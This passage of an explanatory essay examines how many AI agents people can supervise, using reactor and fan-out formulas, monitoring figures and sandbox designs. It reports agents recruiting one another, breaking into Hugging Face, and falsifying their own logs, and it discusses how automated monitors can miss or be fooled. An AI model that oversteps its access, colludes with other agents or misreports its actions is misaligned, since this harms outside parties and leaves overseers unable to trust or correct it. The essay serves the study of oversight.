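A simple formula shows what keeps such an event small. Let R be the average number of other agents that each misbehaving agent draws in. If R is below 1, a single misbehaving agent leads on average to this many in total, counting itself:

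$$N = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

| R | Average total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Can keep growing until no agents are left to join |

Reactor physicists use the same formula for neutrons in a core just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both a core and a group of agents need a margin below that point, because a small rise in R near 1 greatly increases the total.

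Companies can lower R by closing the channels between agents, running several different models or limiting how many agents share a service. OpenAI is restricting network access for its research systems and adding independent layers of protection. But it also trains its models to work together through an official tool, because that makes them more useful, and it believes this training gave them the habit of improvising other channels. R therefore depends partly on how a company trains its models, and closing one channel may not be enough.

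### Who was watching

The people who noticed the message board in May and June worked for OpenAI, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn how important it was. An outside company, Hugging Face, publicly raised the alarm. This fits the Halden finding that an advisor kept a more independent view in a separate room than beside the crew.

After the event, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They were unpaid but received about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also says that some editing decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage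 companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR's account is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but the investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The records were also less reliable than a control room's instruments. METR found clear evidence in 96 of about 1,300 agent logs, or 7 percent, that the agent had made the log misrepresent what it did. All these cases were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR read. An agent may also have a reason to falsify its logs, whereas the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island were an accident.

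METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one case, invented differences between two datasets in another, and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled it on purpose. A reviewer adds little if it shares the habits of the agent it reviews, just as the imaginary engineer adds little by nearly always agreeing with the crew.

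Both companies have since made commitments. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and it began with six (The Indian Express, *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*). METR wants independent researchers to go further and investigate whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedy would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

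Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to an engineer watching from another room. Their value will depend on whether they see live records and have the authority to stop a run, since access alone would only let them explain an accident afterwards.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this, called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich helped develop it in the early 2000s:

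$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. The formula adds 1 for the robot the person is currently attending to.

If an agent works well for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, one person can supervise ten agents, a fan-out of 10. Every 50 minutes, the supervisor gives each agent its 5 minutes, and no agent waits. At that ratio, 30,000 agents would need 3,000 people on duty at any moment.

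The formula gives an upper limit, and it assumes that the agents need help one at a time. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits 45 minutes for the supervisor. Even when agents stop for unrelated reasons, their requests will sometimes overlap. If working times and help times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distributions that queueing theory usually assumes, an agent that needs help waits about 10 minutes on average, twice as long as the help takes.

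For reactor modules with a neglect time of 72 hours and an interaction time of 15 minutes, the formula gives a limit of 289 modules per person. No regulator would accept that, because an earthquake could trip them all at once and the operator has other work.

The formula also assumes that a unit in trouble is easy to spot, as a robot is when it gets stuck and stops moving. A misbehaving agent may still look productive. During the Hugging Face attack, one person would have needed more than 23 hours to spend two minutes reading each participant's activity. The agents got from their first commands to administrator access in 13 hours.

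### How much people actually review

Developers have largely stopped expecting a person to check every action. Anthropic studied about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. At Anthropic, Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

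Mint also reports Anthropic's figures for what happens to the agents' actions on their way to a person:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions that an automated monitor analysed in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions that the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 |
| Agent records flagged for further automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases that reached a person | About 50 a week |

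A billion decisions a month is about 370 every second. If a person took ten seconds over each one, Anthropic would need about 3,700 reviewers working at any moment. Reviewing fifty cases a week at two hours each would take two or three people. The automated filter makes supervision practical, so the safety case depends mostly on the filter and only slightly on the number of supervisors.

These figures show how much the filter passes on, but not how much it misses. If ten records a week were dangerous, and the filter flagged 90 percent of them and then sent 90 percent of those to a person, about two a week would never reach a person, or roughly 100 a year. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its automation, and they propose measures for tracking this.

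### The case for automated monitors

The laboratories argue that monitors can give supervisors something like NuScale's automatic protection. A monitor can check every action before it happens, and it doesn't get bored, which deals with part of the problem Bainbridge described. Another Anthropic system reviews records afterwards for behaviour that develops slowly across several agents, which a person reading one record at a time would probably miss.

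OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some of the runs involved in the attack. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. OpenAI's monitors read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. METR found that the agents hadn't tried to disguise that reasoning, even though many wanted to alter the record of what they did.

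This is good evidence that monitors could have caught an incident like the one in July, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next one, because OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for. Reading agents' reasoning also helps only while they don't disguise it, and a company that punished agents for what they wrote in their reasoning might teach them to disguise it.

Automated reviewers have had mixed results in other jobs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. In a different system, Claude checks its own conversations with users for signs of misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this system found 78 percent of the conversations that a more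 expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. That comparison leaves out any conversation that both systems missed, and it concerns users' misuse of a chatbot, not the conduct of agents.

The nuclear regulators' view is that nobody can yet quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and this applies to these monitors too. A fixed temperature limit can catch most of a learned controller's dangerous mistakes, but no single measurement shows that an agent is misbehaving. Developers therefore use another AI model to monitor the agent, and that model may share the agent's blind spots.

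Developers can still borrow the idea of separate sensors by recording agents' actions somewhere the agents can't reach. They can also set simple fixed limits where they make sense, such as a cap on spending or a list of websites an agent may contact. An engineer can test such limits without understanding the model.

### Work where a small team is enough

The nuclear reasoning carries over to some work. For example, 200 agents might each update one part of a company's software overnight. Each agent would have its own copy of the code, with no internet connection, no passwords and no services shared with other agents. Its changes would reach the real software only after they passed tests and a person approved them.

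Nobody has to act during the night, because nothing outside the copies can change. If an agent behaves oddly, the supervisor can delete its copy and lose only a few hours of work. The agents can't recruit one another. Engineers can also test the arrangement without predicting what the model will do, by running a program that tries to break out or damage the real software. The result would still be valid if the company switched models, as long as the barriers stayed the same and the new model wasn't much better than the test program at finding holes.

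OpenAI also believed its agents were isolated, but the shared package server left a gap. A company would do better to give each agent its own read-only set of packages, though this takes more storage and is less convenient. It would also need to check that nothing hidden in an approved change could run on other machines later.

People still have to approve the changes. If each change takes 10 minutes to review, 200 of them take a little over 33 hours, so one person can supervise the agents overnight but can't review all their changes by the next afternoon. Checking a random sample of 20 is faster but much less reliable. If 20 of the 200 changes had a serious flaw, the sample would miss all of them about 11 percent of the time, and if only four did, about 65 percent of the time. Automated tests can catch many flaws before the review, but the company should expect to need some of the people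 it saved at night to check the work in the morning.

Other work can meet the same conditions if a company builds in a delay or a limit. An agent that drafts payments could hold them in a queue for 24 hours so that a person has time to cancel a wrong one. An agent that answers customers could offer refunds only up to a fixed daily total, shared by all copies of the agent so that the total still applies if they all make the same mistake. Like the mechanical stop on a reactor's control drums, the limit holds whether or not anyone notices the mistake.

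Agents that test other companies' security, manage live systems or hold passwords to outside services are much harder to supervise this way, because their mistakes can spread beyond the company within hours and some can't be undone. The company could still start with one supervisor for every few agents and record how often people had to step in, how quickly they noticed problems, and whether several agents needed help at once. If the results stayed good for months, through model updates and busy periods, the company would have evidence for giving each supervisor more agents.
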